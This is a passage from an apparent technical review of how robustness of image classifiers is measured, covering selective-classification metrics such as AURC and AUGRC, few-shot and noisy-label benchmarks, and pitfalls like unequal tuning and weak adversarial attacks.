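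The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, includes the mistakes themselves. It averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Averaging the ten risks gives 0.113 for P and 0.034 for Q, which puts Q ahead. (Implementations differ in detail. The code that Jaeger and colleagues published interpolates between points and would give 0.093 and 0.029.)

A variant called excess AURC (e-AURC) subtracts the AURC that the same answers would have with a perfect ranking, to measure the confidence score separately from the classifier. But P then scores 0 and Q scores 0.024, so P again looks better. A researcher comparing confidence scores on one fixed classifier may want that separation, but it is misleading if the method that produces the confidence also changes the classifier, as many do.

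### FD-Shifts

Jaeger and colleagues argue that four research fields have been working on the same problem without comparing their methods. One detects misclassified images, one detects unknown classes, one studies rejection and one estimates uncertainty. All say they want to stop classifiers from failing silently, but each has its own metrics and baselines. Jaeger and colleagues identify three pitfalls in these tests and draw a requirement from each:

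| Pitfall | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Each field has its own metrics, which exclude some methods or ignore changes in accuracy | One score that works for any confidence measure and includes the method's effect on the classifier |
| Most tests cover only one source of failure | Tests with many kinds of shift as well as ordinary images |
| Tests of unknown-class detection count outliers instead of the classifier's mistakes | Scores based on the classifier's own failures |

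The third pitfall covers two problems that Spratling also raises: detection tests do not count wrong labels on known objects, and the line between ordinary images and outliers is arbitrary.

Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, uses AURC and covers standard test images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes, images from new hospitals and camera locations, and unknown classes. The data come from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Camelyon17 (tissue images), wildlife photographs and an ImageNet subset. They compared twelve confidence scores on convolutional networks and nine on a vision transformer, a newer type of network. When testing on unknown classes, they dropped the images of known classes that the classifier got wrong, so the result mainly reflects how well the score separates unknown objects from known ones.

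Four of the scores show the main pattern. Plain softmax is the usual maximum probability. Softmax with dropout averages the probabilities over 50 runs, switching off random parts of the network in each. ConfidNet trains an extra network to predict the probability of the right class, and maximum logit uses the highest raw score before softmax. Their AURCs for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100 were:

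| Score | Standard test | Corrupted | Unknown: CIFAR-10 | Unknown: SVHN | Unknown: TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.070 | 0.289 | 0.312 | 0.533 | 0.321 |
| Softmax with dropout | 0.067 | 0.269 | 0.311 | 0.546 | 0.318 |
| ConfidNet | 0.073 | 0.290 | 0.321 | 0.552 | 0.285 |
| Maximum logit | 0.088 | 0.312 | 0.318 | 0.544 | 0.270 |

Maximum logit was the best of all twelve scores on TinyImageNet but worse than plain softmax in every other column. Across the study, one of the two softmax scores was usually best or close to it, except on unknown classes. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method they tested beat this simple baseline across a realistic range of failures. Methods designed for unknown classes had an advantage when the unknown images came from a very different collection.

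Camelyon17 is an exception to the softmax lead. On images from the original hospitals, DeepGamblers, which learns when to abstain, had an AURC of 0.004, compared with 0.010 for plain softmax. At a new hospital, DeepGamblers scored 0.218 and plain softmax 0.143. A developer who tested only on images from the original hospitals would have picked the method that did worse at the new one.

ConfidNet's results resemble the example of P and Q. Its original publication reported that ConfidNet had a better AUROC than softmax with dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and softmax with dropout had a slightly better AURC on both datasets.

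They also found that rounding can make softmax confidence look worse than it is. A very accurate network gives many images a confidence so close to 1 that a computer stores it as exactly 1, so those images can't be ranked against each other. On CIFAR-10, calculating the vision transformer's softmax with 64-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones raised the AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9%, with no change to the network or its labels. Many new methods improve on the baseline by less than these nine points, so a reader should check the numerical precision before believing that a new score beats softmax.

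### Mistakes made with high confidence

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) describes a weakness of AURC itself. The paper partly revises the earlier advice to use AURC from Jaeger, Lüth and Bungert, who also worked on this paper.

The weakness arises because selective risk divides the number of errors by the number of answers given, so a few confident errors can determine the result. If only the most confident answer is wrong, the risk is 100% when the system gives one answer, 50% when it gives two and 33% when it gives three. With ten answers ranked by confidence, moving an error from second place to first adds 0.1 to the AURC, while moving it from tenth to ninth adds only 0.011.

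Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the number of errors on accepted images by the number of all images instead of the number accepted. If P answers seven of ten photographs and gets one wrong, its selective risk is 1/7 and its generalised risk is 1/10. Selective risk gives the chance of a mistake for a patient whose scan the system has accepted. Generalised risk gives the chance that a new patient will receive a wrong answer, before anyone knows whether the system will accept the scan.

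The area under the generalised risk curve is the AUGRC, which is also an average over all levels of coverage. Moving an error up one place among ten always adds 0.01, wherever it starts. If a is the accuracy and AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, then

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ · (1 − a)².

This is half the probability that, of two randomly drawn predictions, either both are wrong or the only wrong one has the higher confidence. The formula also guarantees that improving either accuracy or AUROC while the other stays fixed lowers the AUGRC. AURC offers no such guarantee, as two more systems with ten answers each show:

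| System | Right answers | Places of the errors | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1.00 | 0.113 | 0.080 |
| Q | 9 | 8 | 0.78 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| R | 8 | 1, 10 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| S | 7 | 4, 5, 6 | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.165 |

R has higher accuracy, a higher AUROC and a better AUGRC than S, but a worse AURC because its most confident answer is wrong. Which system is better depends on the coverage. S is better for an operator who needs only the three safest answers, because it gets all three right, and R is better for one who needs five or more. For a particular product, the selective risk at the planned coverage is more informative than the AURC or the AUGRC. Traub and colleagues likewise suggest restricting the AUGRC to part of the curve if an application will never use the rest.

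The same reversal occurred with real classifiers. On CIFAR-10, DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and a better ranking than a dropout-based score, but a worse AURC. Four of its 446 errors, all made with high confidence, caused most of the early peaks in its risk curve. Traub and colleagues found that many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled. So a method can get a worse AURC for disagreeing with a wrong label.

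They then reran the FD-Shifts comparison on ordinary test images with 13 confidence scores. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the three best methods on five of the six datasets. The rankings under both metrics were stable across 500 random resamples of each test set, so chance in the choice of test images is unlikely to explain the change. The FD-Shifts result for softmax confidence also relied on AURC. Its finding that elaborate methods did not clearly outperform softmax confidence matters more than the exact order of the leading scores.

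### One score for unknown objects and another for errors

All the systems described so far use one confidence score for every kind of failure. But the best score for spotting an object from an unknown class, such as a calculator, may not be the best for spotting a wrong label, such as a radio labelled as a phone. The joint test that Li and colleagues ran on OpenOOD therefore uses two scores, each with its own threshold. The system first checks whether the object seems to belong to a known class, then whether the label seems right, and answers only if the image passes both checks.

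Suppose the test contains 100 photographs of phones and radios and 50 of calculators, and the system answers 80 of them. It labels 72 phones and radios correctly, gets three wrong and mistakes five calculators for phones or radios. Its precision, the share of its answers that are right, is 72/80, or 90%. Its recall, the share of all known images that get a right answer, is 72/100, or 72%. The F1 score combines the two:

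F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall),

which is 80% here. DS-F1, where DS stands for double scoring, is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds reaches on the evaluation images.

DS-AURC extends AURC in a similar way. Coverage is the share of known images that the system accepts, and risk counts both wrong labels and accepted unknown objects as errors. Several pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so the metric uses the pair with the lowest risk at each coverage level and averages those risks.

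Li and colleagues motivate the metrics by comparing two networks trained on CIFAR-100, one in the ordinary way and one with CutMix, which pastes part of one training photograph into another. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate. It was also better at telling CIFAR-100 images from MNIST digits when unknowns were scored with KLM, which compares an image's softmax probabilities with the typical ones for each class. But it was worse at separating its errors from its correct answers on known images, and it scored worse on both DS metrics.

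That verdict depends on which score is used for unknowns. The next table gives DS-F1 for the full near and far sets, always with softmax confidence as the score for errors. OpenMax, in the last row, estimates a separate probability that an object is unknown.

| Score for unknowns | Near, ordinary | Near, CutMix | Far, ordinary | Far, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 67.4% | 66.0% | 57.0% | 55.6% |
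| KLM | 67.4% | 66.0% | 57.1% | 55.9% |
| KNN | 67.7% | 66.6% | 58.3% | 59.8% |
| OpenMax | 67.4% | 66.1% | 57.1% | 60.8% |

Ordinary training is better on near unknowns in every row. On far unknowns, CutMix is better with KNN or OpenMax, and DS-AURC gives the same result. A developer who can choose the score should compare whole systems, each with its best combination of training and scores.

The near columns also show that a second score adds little when unknown objects resemble the known ones. With ordinary training, the best of the many scores Li and colleagues tried raised DS-F1 by about 0.3 points on near unknowns, compared with about two points on far ones. On ImageNet, the best gain on near unknowns was under 0.2 points. DS-AURC improved more there, from 0.241 to 0.226, but still less than on far unknowns, where it fell from 0.098 to 0.077. Changing the training helped more with near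 unknowns than adding a second score did. SURE+, a recipe that Li and colleagues propose, raised DS-F1 from 67.4% to 70.7% on CIFAR-100 with softmax confidence alone, partly because it increased accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%.

A gain over single scoring means little by itself, because the definition rules out a loss. If the second score is useless, a threshold low enough to let everything through restores the single-score result. The more serious limitation is that the test picks its thresholds using the answers. In use, an operator has to set them in advance. Li and colleagues simulated this by choosing thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the unknown images and testing with MNIST:

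| Scores in use | F1 with thresholds chosen in advance | Best possible F1 on the test images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 26.0% | 31.9% |

Using both scores was still best, but by only about one point, and the system scored almost six points below its DS-F1. The ideal confidence threshold had dropped from 0.93 on the validation images to 0.37 on the test images. DS-F1 is therefore an optimistic limit on what a system could achieve, and the score with thresholds chosen in advance is closer to what an operator would get.

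Like AUPR, F1 also depends on how common unknown objects are. If the earlier example had 500 calculators instead of 50, the same system with the same thresholds would accept 50 of them. Precision would fall from 90% to 58% and F1 from 80% to 64%.

### Rejection under attack

Rejection could protect a classifier from adversarial examples it would otherwise mislabel, but only if its confidence in those wrong labels is low. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) tested this in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* with six existing methods of adversarial training. They kept the network, image augmentation and training budget the same across methods and measured accuracy and AUGRC on clean, corrupted and attacked CIFAR images.

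They found that higher accuracy under attack doesn't reliably go with a better AUGRC. One of their examples is IKL-AT, a recent method that keeps a network's outputs on clean and attacked images close together. Compared with standard adversarial training, it had higher accuracy (69.9% against 68.1%) but a worse AUGRC (0.080 against 0.079), when both are averages over clean and attacked images. Separating the two kinds of image changes the interpretation. These are the averages over the four kinds of augmentation on CIFAR-10:

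| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | AUGRC, clean | AUGRC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.5% | 51.6% | 0.032 | 0.125 |
| IKL-AT | 84.0% | 55.8% | 0.042 | 0.118 |

IKL-AT was better on both measures under attack, and its average was worse only because of its results on clean images. Its clean accuracy was only half a point lower, so most of that loss must come from ranking errors less well. TRADES, an older method, is a better example of the problem under attack. With basic augmentation, its accuracy on attacked images was higher than that of standard adversarial training (52.9% compared with 51.6%), but its AUGRC was worse (0.128 compared with 0.123).

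Sournac and colleagues measured what share of attacked images a system could answer with an error rate of 5%. Three of the stronger methods could answer between 18% and 26%, even though they label about half of the attacked images correctly. Many of their wrong answers had such high confidence that a threshold strict enough to exclude them also excluded a large share of the right ones.

Their own method, EV-AT, has the network output an amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount gives numbers α₁ to α_C for the C classes, and the probability of class c is α_c divided by their sum. During training, the method searches for the small image change that most alters the logarithms of these numbers, then adjusts the network to reduce the effect. On CIFAR-10, EV-AT averaged 71.8% accuracy and an AUGRC of 0.065 over clean and attacked images. TRADES-AWP, the existing method with the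 best balance, averaged 70.3% and 0.077.

The improvement held for two network designs and several attacks, but all the tests used small CIFAR images. Sournac and colleagues were also evaluating their own method. The main attack, AutoAttack, searches only for a change that makes the label wrong. An attacker who knew that the system rejected uncertain images would search for a change that also kept the confidence above the threshold, which could reduce the coverage at 5% risk even further.

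## How is learning from few or mislabelled examples scored?

Most of the tests so far take a trained classifier and change the images it has to label. Testing how well a network can learn to recognise valve radios from three photographs, or phones from a marketplace's faulty labels, requires changing the training data and retraining. The score therefore describes a learning method, not a finished model. Three other photographs of valve radios would have produced a different classifier, possibly a much worse one.

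### Episodes and their confidence intervals

Few-shot tests measure how well a network learns from few examples by repeating the learning many times. In each repetition, called an n-way k-shot episode, the tester picks n classes that were absent from training and gives the network k labelled images of each, called the support set. The network then labels other images of the same classes, called the query set. A 5-way 1-shot episode usually has 15 query images per class, so the network gets five labelled images and must label 75 others. Guessing would score 20%. The tester then resets the network, draws another episode, and averages the accuracy over several hundred episodes.

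The most common dataset for this, miniImageNet, has 100 ImageNet classes with 600 small photographs each. Developers train on 64 of the classes, tune on 16 and draw the test episodes from the other 20. Only the new classes have few examples, because the network has already trained on 38,400 labelled photographs of other classes. Prototypical Networks, a standard method, averages the features of each class's support images and gives a query image the label of the class with the nearest average.

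Papers usually report the mean accuracy with a 95% confidence interval of ±1.96σ/√T, where σ is the standard deviation of accuracy across episodes and T is the number of episodes. If σ is 10 points, 600 episodes give ±0.8 points. Drawing more episodes can make this interval arbitrarily narrow, even when they all come from a small pool of photographs.

Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, show how misleading this can be. One of their test sets, of textures, has only 840 images. Six hundred episodes with five classes, five support images and 15 query images per class need 60,000 images, so each one appears about 71 times. They compared a simple classifier on the features of two pretrained networks, CLIP and DINO, with and without this reuse:

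| Features | Images reused across episodes | No image used twice |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 79.6% ± 0.5 | 84.0% ± 4.5 |
| DINO | 83.3% ± 0.5 | 86.1% ± 4.7 |

DINO is clearly ahead when episodes can reuse images, but the intervals overlap when they can't. The narrow interval, calculated with reuse, covers the variation from drawing new episodes from the same 840 images. The wide one, calculated without reuse, covers the variation from drawing new images from the same source, which is usually what a reader wants to know.

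A paired test gives a more precise comparison from the same data. The tester runs both methods on identical episodes and averages the difference between them, so an unusually hard episode affects both. In one comparison on traffic signs, the two methods' accuracies had a correlation of 0.675. If both have the same standard deviation, the interval for their difference is 43% narrower than with separate episodes. The choice of test can also reverse the result. On the traffic signs, one combination of CLIP with a simple classifier came out worse than a version of DINO with further training when compared using ordinary intervals, but better in the paired test.

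### What Meta-Dataset changed

Real tasks rarely have exactly five classes with equal numbers of examples. Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Dataset*, therefore drew episodes from ten collections, including birds, fungi, aircraft, drawings and handwritten characters. Most collections supply between 5 and 50 classes per episode, and some classes get many more examples than others. Two collections, Traffic Signs and MSCOCO (photographs of common objects), supply no training classes. These two combine scarce data with a shift in the type of image, because the network has to learn new classes from a source it has never seen.

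The table gives accuracies for three methods after training on ImageNet alone. Fine-tuning trains a new output layer on the support images and can also adjust the rest of the network. Proto-MAML starts from the class averages that Prototypical Networks uses, then takes a few training steps.

| Test images | Fine-tuning | Prototypical Networks | Proto-MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 57.3% | 68.8% | 68.7% |
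| Textures | 69.1% | 66.6% | 66.5% |
| Traffic Signs | 66.8% | 47.1% | 48.8% |
| MSCOCO | 34.9% | 41.0% | 43.7% |
| Mean of all ten | 57.0% | 56.1% | 57.5% |
| Average rank among seven methods | 2.9 | 2.65 | 1.85 |

Triantafillou and colleagues compare methods by average rank, which places Prototypical Networks ahead of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has the higher mean accuracy, largely because it leads by 20 points on traffic signs. Because a rank ignores the size of a lead, the separate results for each dataset are more useful to someone whose images are unlike ImageNet.

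More varied training helped mainly with the kinds of image it included. When Prototypical Networks trained on classes from eight collections instead of one, its accuracy on handwritten characters rose from 60% to 80%, but it fell by about one percentage point on Traffic Signs and MSCOCO, neither of which was used in training.

Meta-Dataset also plots performance against the number of labelled examples per class. Prototypical Networks and Proto-MAML do best with very few examples but soon level off, while fine-tuning keeps improving. Someone with two photographs of each radio may therefore need a different method from someone with 50, which an average over episodes of all sizes would not show. Triantafillou and colleagues recommend publishing the curves along with the averages.

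*Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021) uses an extended version with 13 collections, five of them reserved for testing. *ANROT-HELANet* (2025) proposes a few-shot method meant to withstand attacks and natural noise. Every query image in a standard episode belongs to one of the classes in the support set, so a high score doesn't show that a classifier can reject unknown classes. For example, a classifier that learned valve radios from three photographs might still label a calculator as a valve radio.

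### Few examples after a great deal of pretraining

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues gave 49% for one-shot and 68% for five-shot learning on miniImageNet as representative results. These match the original scores of Prototypical Networks with a small network. *Depth-guided Geometric Adaptation for Few-shot Image Classification* (2026) includes a comparison that shows scores have risen a lot since then. All the tests have five classes, and the last row shows that paper's own method.

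| Method | One-shot | Five-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Networks, larger network (ResNet-12) | 62.3% | 79.5% |
| SMKD, vision transformer | 74.3% | 88.8% |
| DAFIC, vision transformer with depth maps | 77.7% | 90.4% |

Better networks and preparation account for much of the rise. Prototypical Networks gained about 13 points on the one-shot test with a larger network. Small networks have improved much less. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) reports 52.8% and 69.5% for a new small network. Its rerun of the original Prototypical Networks scored one to two points below the published figures.

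DAFIC learns only from the 64 training classes, but a separate network, trained on outside data, estimates how far away each part of the image is. Hu, Li and colleagues (2022) relied much more on outside data in *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning*. They took a vision transformer that had learned from ImageNet photographs without their labels. With no few-shot training, it scored 97.0% on miniImageNet. But miniImageNet is part of ImageNet, so the network had already learned from photographs of the "new" classes. The same network scored 79.8% on episodes from CIFAR-100, though the small size of those images may explain some of the difference.

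Hu and colleagues acknowledge that outside data may break the rules of few-shot learning, but suggest that the rules themselves may be flawed. A shop that wants to recognise a new radio has little reason to care where the network's knowledge came from, as long as three labelled photographs are enough, but the source matters a great deal when the thing to be recognised is really new, such as the signs of an emerging disease.

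Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, tried to measure that second case. CLIP was almost certainly trained on the classes in the usual tests, so they made it "unlearn" them by shrinking the weights that mattered for those classes but not for others. Then they ran 13 existing few-shot methods on the altered network. One of these, CoOp, learns the text prompts that CLIP compares with each image. Its average accuracy, across seven image collections and between one and 16 examples per class, fell from 71.4% to 15.3%. With 16 examples per class, it reached only 22%.

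The unlearned network is probably a harsher test than a network that had never seen the classes. Before it received any examples, its accuracy was 0.035%, while guessing among as many as 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. Unlearning seems to have steered it away from the right answers, not just removed what it had learned about them. Kravets and colleagues checked their procedure against CLIP models that they trained from scratch without certain ImageNet classes, and found a similar trend. So the direction of the effect is credible, but the size of the drop is less certain. Their new method averaged 56.4% on the unlearned network, which suggests that the examples contained enough information and that the older methods mostly relied on what CLIP had already learned.

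### Random and human labelling errors

To test learning from wrong labels, a tester usually takes a well-labelled dataset such as CIFAR-10 and changes a chosen share of the training labels, leaving the test labels alone. The tester then trains the same network with each method, ideally several times, and compares the test accuracies. With symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any other class. At 40% noise with ten classes, an image of a truck has a 60% chance of keeping its label and about a 4.4% chance of getting each of the other nine. Asymmetric noise changes labels to a similar class, for example from truck to automobile.

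Neither rule depends on the individual photograph, but people are more likely to mislabel a blurry truck than a clear one. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) therefore paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, three to each image. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, has several versions. Taking the majority vote leaves 9% of the labels wrong, while using a single worker's labels leaves about 18% wrong. The "worst" version uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one, which makes 40% of the labels wrong. This version is a useful stress test, but typical workers were much more accurate.

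To test whether human labelling errors are harder to learn from than random ones, Wei and colleagues also made random errors that confused each pair of classes as often as the human errors did. The last column shows how much lower accuracy was with the human errors than with the random ones.

| Method | Clean labels | One worker (17% wrong) | "Worst" (40% wrong) | Cost of human errors, "worst" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
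| Standard training | 92.9% | 85.0% | 77.7% | 9.0 points |
| Co-teaching+ | 92.4% | 89.7% | 83.3% | 2.6 points |
| DivideMix | 95.4% | 95.2% | 92.6% | 0.3 points |

Co-teaching+ uses two networks that pick out probably correct examples for each other. DivideMix also separates likely correct labels from doubtful ones, but still learns from the images with doubtful labels. When trained with 17% of labels wrong, it beat standard training on clean labels, so part of its advantage is better training overall. Its robustness is easier to see by comparing it with its own score on clean labels. It lost 2.8 points when trained on the "worst" labels, while standard training lost 15.2.

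In the 2020 review's example, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93% to 72% with 30% noisy data, while a noise-robust method reached 91% with the same amount of noise. A year later, DivideMix did slightly better, even though more of the labels were wrong and the errors were made by people. But CIFAR-10 is a fairly easy case. On CIFAR-100N, where 40% of the labels are wrong, DivideMix reached 71.1%, compared with 76.7% for standard training on clean labels.

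Results from 2025 and 2026 don't clearly update the review's figures, because the unprotected networks' scores differ so much. An unprotected network trained on the "worst" labels scored 77.7% in Wei and colleagues' test but 61.8% in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026), which used a smaller network. A robust loss, which limits how much a wrong label can affect training, raised the smaller network's score to 82.0%, still below DivideMix's.

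*Step-E* (2025) is more informative because it includes the score with clean labels. On the majority-vote labels, its method raised accuracy from 83.9% to 85.3%, while clean labels gave 85.9%. The method recovered 1.4 of the two points lost to labelling errors, though this was a single run.

Tuning can also affect a method's score. Networks tend to learn the correct labels before they memorise the wrong ones, so test accuracy often rises and then falls during training. Anyone who reports the peak has used clean test labels to find it. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) avoids this by choosing the learning rate on a noisy tenth of the training data and training well past the peak. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) compares methods that receive some clean data, which is an easier task.

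Tuning on noisy labels works well if the errors are random. For a classifier with true accuracy a, symmetric noise at rate ε and K classes, the expected accuracy on the noisy labels is

a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε / (K − 1).

With ten classes and 40% of the test labels wrong, classifiers with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score about 54% and 49%, so the better one still scores higher. This assumes that the classifiers' mistakes are unrelated to the labelling errors.

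### Errors in the test labels

That assumption can fail when the same people or procedures label both the training and the test images. For example, a test set of 1,000 photographs might include 60 walkie-talkies, all of which the sellers listed as phones. Network A has learned to call walkie-talkies phones, and it gets 900 of the other photographs right. Network B recognises 50 of the walkie-talkies as radios, calls the other 10 phones, and gets 890 of the other photographs right. A scores 96% and B 90% on the sellers' labels, but with correct labels A scores 90% and B 94%.

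In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten popular test sets for label errors. A program flagged images whose label disagreed with a trained network's prediction. Five online workers then checked each flagged image, or a sample of the flagged images in the largest sets. Confirmed errors made up at least 3.3% of a test set on average, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST to about 10% in QuickDraw, a collection of drawings. The rate was 0.54% in CIFAR-10 and 5.8% in ImageNet.

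Experts later examined some of the ImageNet images that the program hadn't flagged and found problems with 16% of them, which would bring the total to nearly 20%. But most of the problem images showed several objects or fitted neither of the labels offered. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images had a label that the experts would clearly replace with the program's suggestion.

Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but the ranking changed a lot on the 1,428 images for which the workers agreed on a different label. On those images, NASNet fell from first under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the labellers' systematic mistakes more thoroughly.

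The selection of images probably exaggerates this reversal. A ResNet-50 had flagged them, and an image counted as correctable only if the workers preferred that network's prediction to the official label. This favours ResNet-50, which rose to second place, and perhaps also the closely related ResNet-18.

Northcutt and colleagues also estimated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on the corrected labels once such images made up 9% of the ImageNet test set, instead of 2.9%. ResNet-50 would still score higher on the original labels. A company's own data may well contain that many errors, so Northcutt and colleagues advise developers to get the test labels right even if they can only afford lower-quality labels for training.

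## Why are robustness results from different papers hard to compare?

Correcting only the labels of a test set can change which of two networks scores higher. Experiments in different papers usually differ in much more than the labels. Researchers may use different images, tune their methods more or less carefully, attack them with different strength, or train them on different data. Any of these differences can change a score by more than the improvement reported for a new method.

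### Different tests for the same aim

"Robust" can refer to performance on different tests. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under attack. On the project page, Croce and colleagues also run four of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. Three of the four had adversarial training.

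| Network | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 74.4% |
| Engstrom2019 | 49.3% | 38.8% |
| Rice2020 | 53.4% | 22.0% |
| Carmon2019 | 59.5% | 31.1% |

Ordinary training would rank last in a paper that tested only under attack but first in one that tested only in fog. Fog is one of a collection of corruptions, and adversarial training helps when results are averaged over the whole collection. Two papers could therefore use the same corrupted images and reach opposite conclusions about adversarial training if one reported the result for fog and the other reported the average.

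The earlier papers that Spratling lists as testing more than one property use at least seven different combinations of tests. Even when one paper reports many tests, the results may not all describe the same classifier. One group measured standard accuracy and performance on corruptions, attacks and unknown classes, but trained slightly different models for each. Another measured how well a classifier rejected unknown classes, but measured its standard accuracy before modifying it to reject anything. FD-Shifts and OpenOOD addressed similar problems by rerunning many methods under one set of metrics.

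Small differences in procedure can also affect results. Until May 2022, RobustBench enlarged and cropped the ImageNet-C images before testing, although they were already the right size. When Croce and colleagues removed this step, the top two entries changed places.

### Unequal tuning

Most training methods have settings that researchers must choose, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the network's weights. If researchers try 100 settings for their new method but copy the old method's settings from an earlier paper, some of the new method's improvement over the old one may come from the extra tuning.

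*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measured how much of the claimed progress in domain generalisation remained when the methods were tuned equally. In this field, a classifier trains on images from several sources, called domains, and then has to label images from a new one. The PACS collection, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, so a classifier might train on the first three and be tested on the sketches.

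Their testbed, DomainBed, has seven such collections and nine training methods. One method is plain training, which minimises the error on all the training images together. The other eight add something meant to help with new domains, such as giving more weight to domains with larger errors or pushing the network to produce similar features for every domain. For each method and each held-out domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the whole study twice with new random choices, for a total of 45,900 networks.

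Someone then has to pick one of the 20 results without knowing how well each will do on the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of picking. The first uses spare images from the training domains. The second leaves out one training domain at a time and measures accuracy on it. The third uses images from the test domain. They don't consider this third way valid, because a real developer would have no such images. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven collections.

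| Images used to choose the settings | Plain training | Best of the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
| One training domain left out at a time | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) |
| Test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) |

No method beat plain training by more than one point on average, regardless of how the settings were chosen. Changing how the settings were chosen made a larger difference, shifting the score of plain training itself by about five points.

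About two thirds of that five-point range comes from a single collection, Coloured MNIST, in which a digit's colour is a clue that can mislead in a new domain. Without that collection, plain training's scores would range only from 68.7% to 70.7%. On Coloured MNIST, the gain from IRM, a method introduced in the same 2019 paper as the collection, also depends on the selection rule. With settings chosen on the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and plain training 58.5%. With settings chosen on the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and plain training 52.0%. Researchers who chose IRM's settings on the test domain but plain training's on the training domains would find IRM 18 points ahead.

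Plain training in DomainBed also beat the best earlier published results, for example by 67.5% to 65.5% on Office-Home, a set of pictures of household and office objects. But this comparison between papers has the problem DomainBed was built to avoid, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier work, varied the training images more and tuned carefully. On Rotated MNIST they also used more data, dividing all the MNIST digits among the domains instead of building every domain from the same 1,000 digits, as is usual. They acknowledge that some of the older methods might beat plain training if they used similar techniques.

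DomainBed is strong evidence that unequal conditions can produce apparent progress, but weaker evidence that none of the eight methods helps. Trying twenty random combinations of settings may favour plain training, because a more complicated method has more settings to tune.

### Attacks of different strength

Nobody can check every small change to an image, so testers run an attack and count the images on which it fails. The result is only an upper bound on the network's worst-case accuracy, and a weaker attack makes the network look more robust.

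Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain why the most popular attack, PGD, can fail. PGD takes steps of a fixed size along the gradient, which indicates how changing each pixel would affect the network's error. If the step size is wrong, the search can stall. The gradient can also vanish when the network is extremely confident, because the computer rounds very small numbers to zero, leaving the attack nothing to follow. In one such network, dividing all the raw scores by a constant changed none of the labels but made the attack work much better, which showed that the network's apparent robustness had come partly from the scale of its scores.

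Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four different attacks, one of which uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network withstands all four. The settings are the same for every network, so the result doesn't depend on how much effort the tester put into tuning the attack. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published networks. Accuracy was lower than in the original paper for 48 of them and 0.03 points higher for the other. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight of those. Some papers had tested on only part of the test set, which may explain a few of the small differences but not the large ones.

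Four of the CIFAR-10 results show what this did to the order:

| Training method | Published accuracy under attack | With AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 36.5% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| Standard adversarial training | 47.0% | 44.0% |

In the published figures, standard adversarial training was far behind the other three methods. When tested with AutoAttack, it beats the two that had the best published figures. Much of the field's apparent progress beyond the standard method therefore came from testing with weak attacks.

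RobustBench made AutoAttack the standard test. Croce and colleagues run it themselves on the networks that researchers submit, with a fixed limit on how much each image can be changed. If anyone finds a stronger attack on a network, the leaderboard shows the lower accuracy. RobustBench excludes three kinds of classifier: those whose gradients are mostly zero, those with random outputs, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each image they label. All three can defeat the usual attacks without being much more robust. These rules make the results more reliable but exclude some serious approaches, including classifiers that adapt during use.

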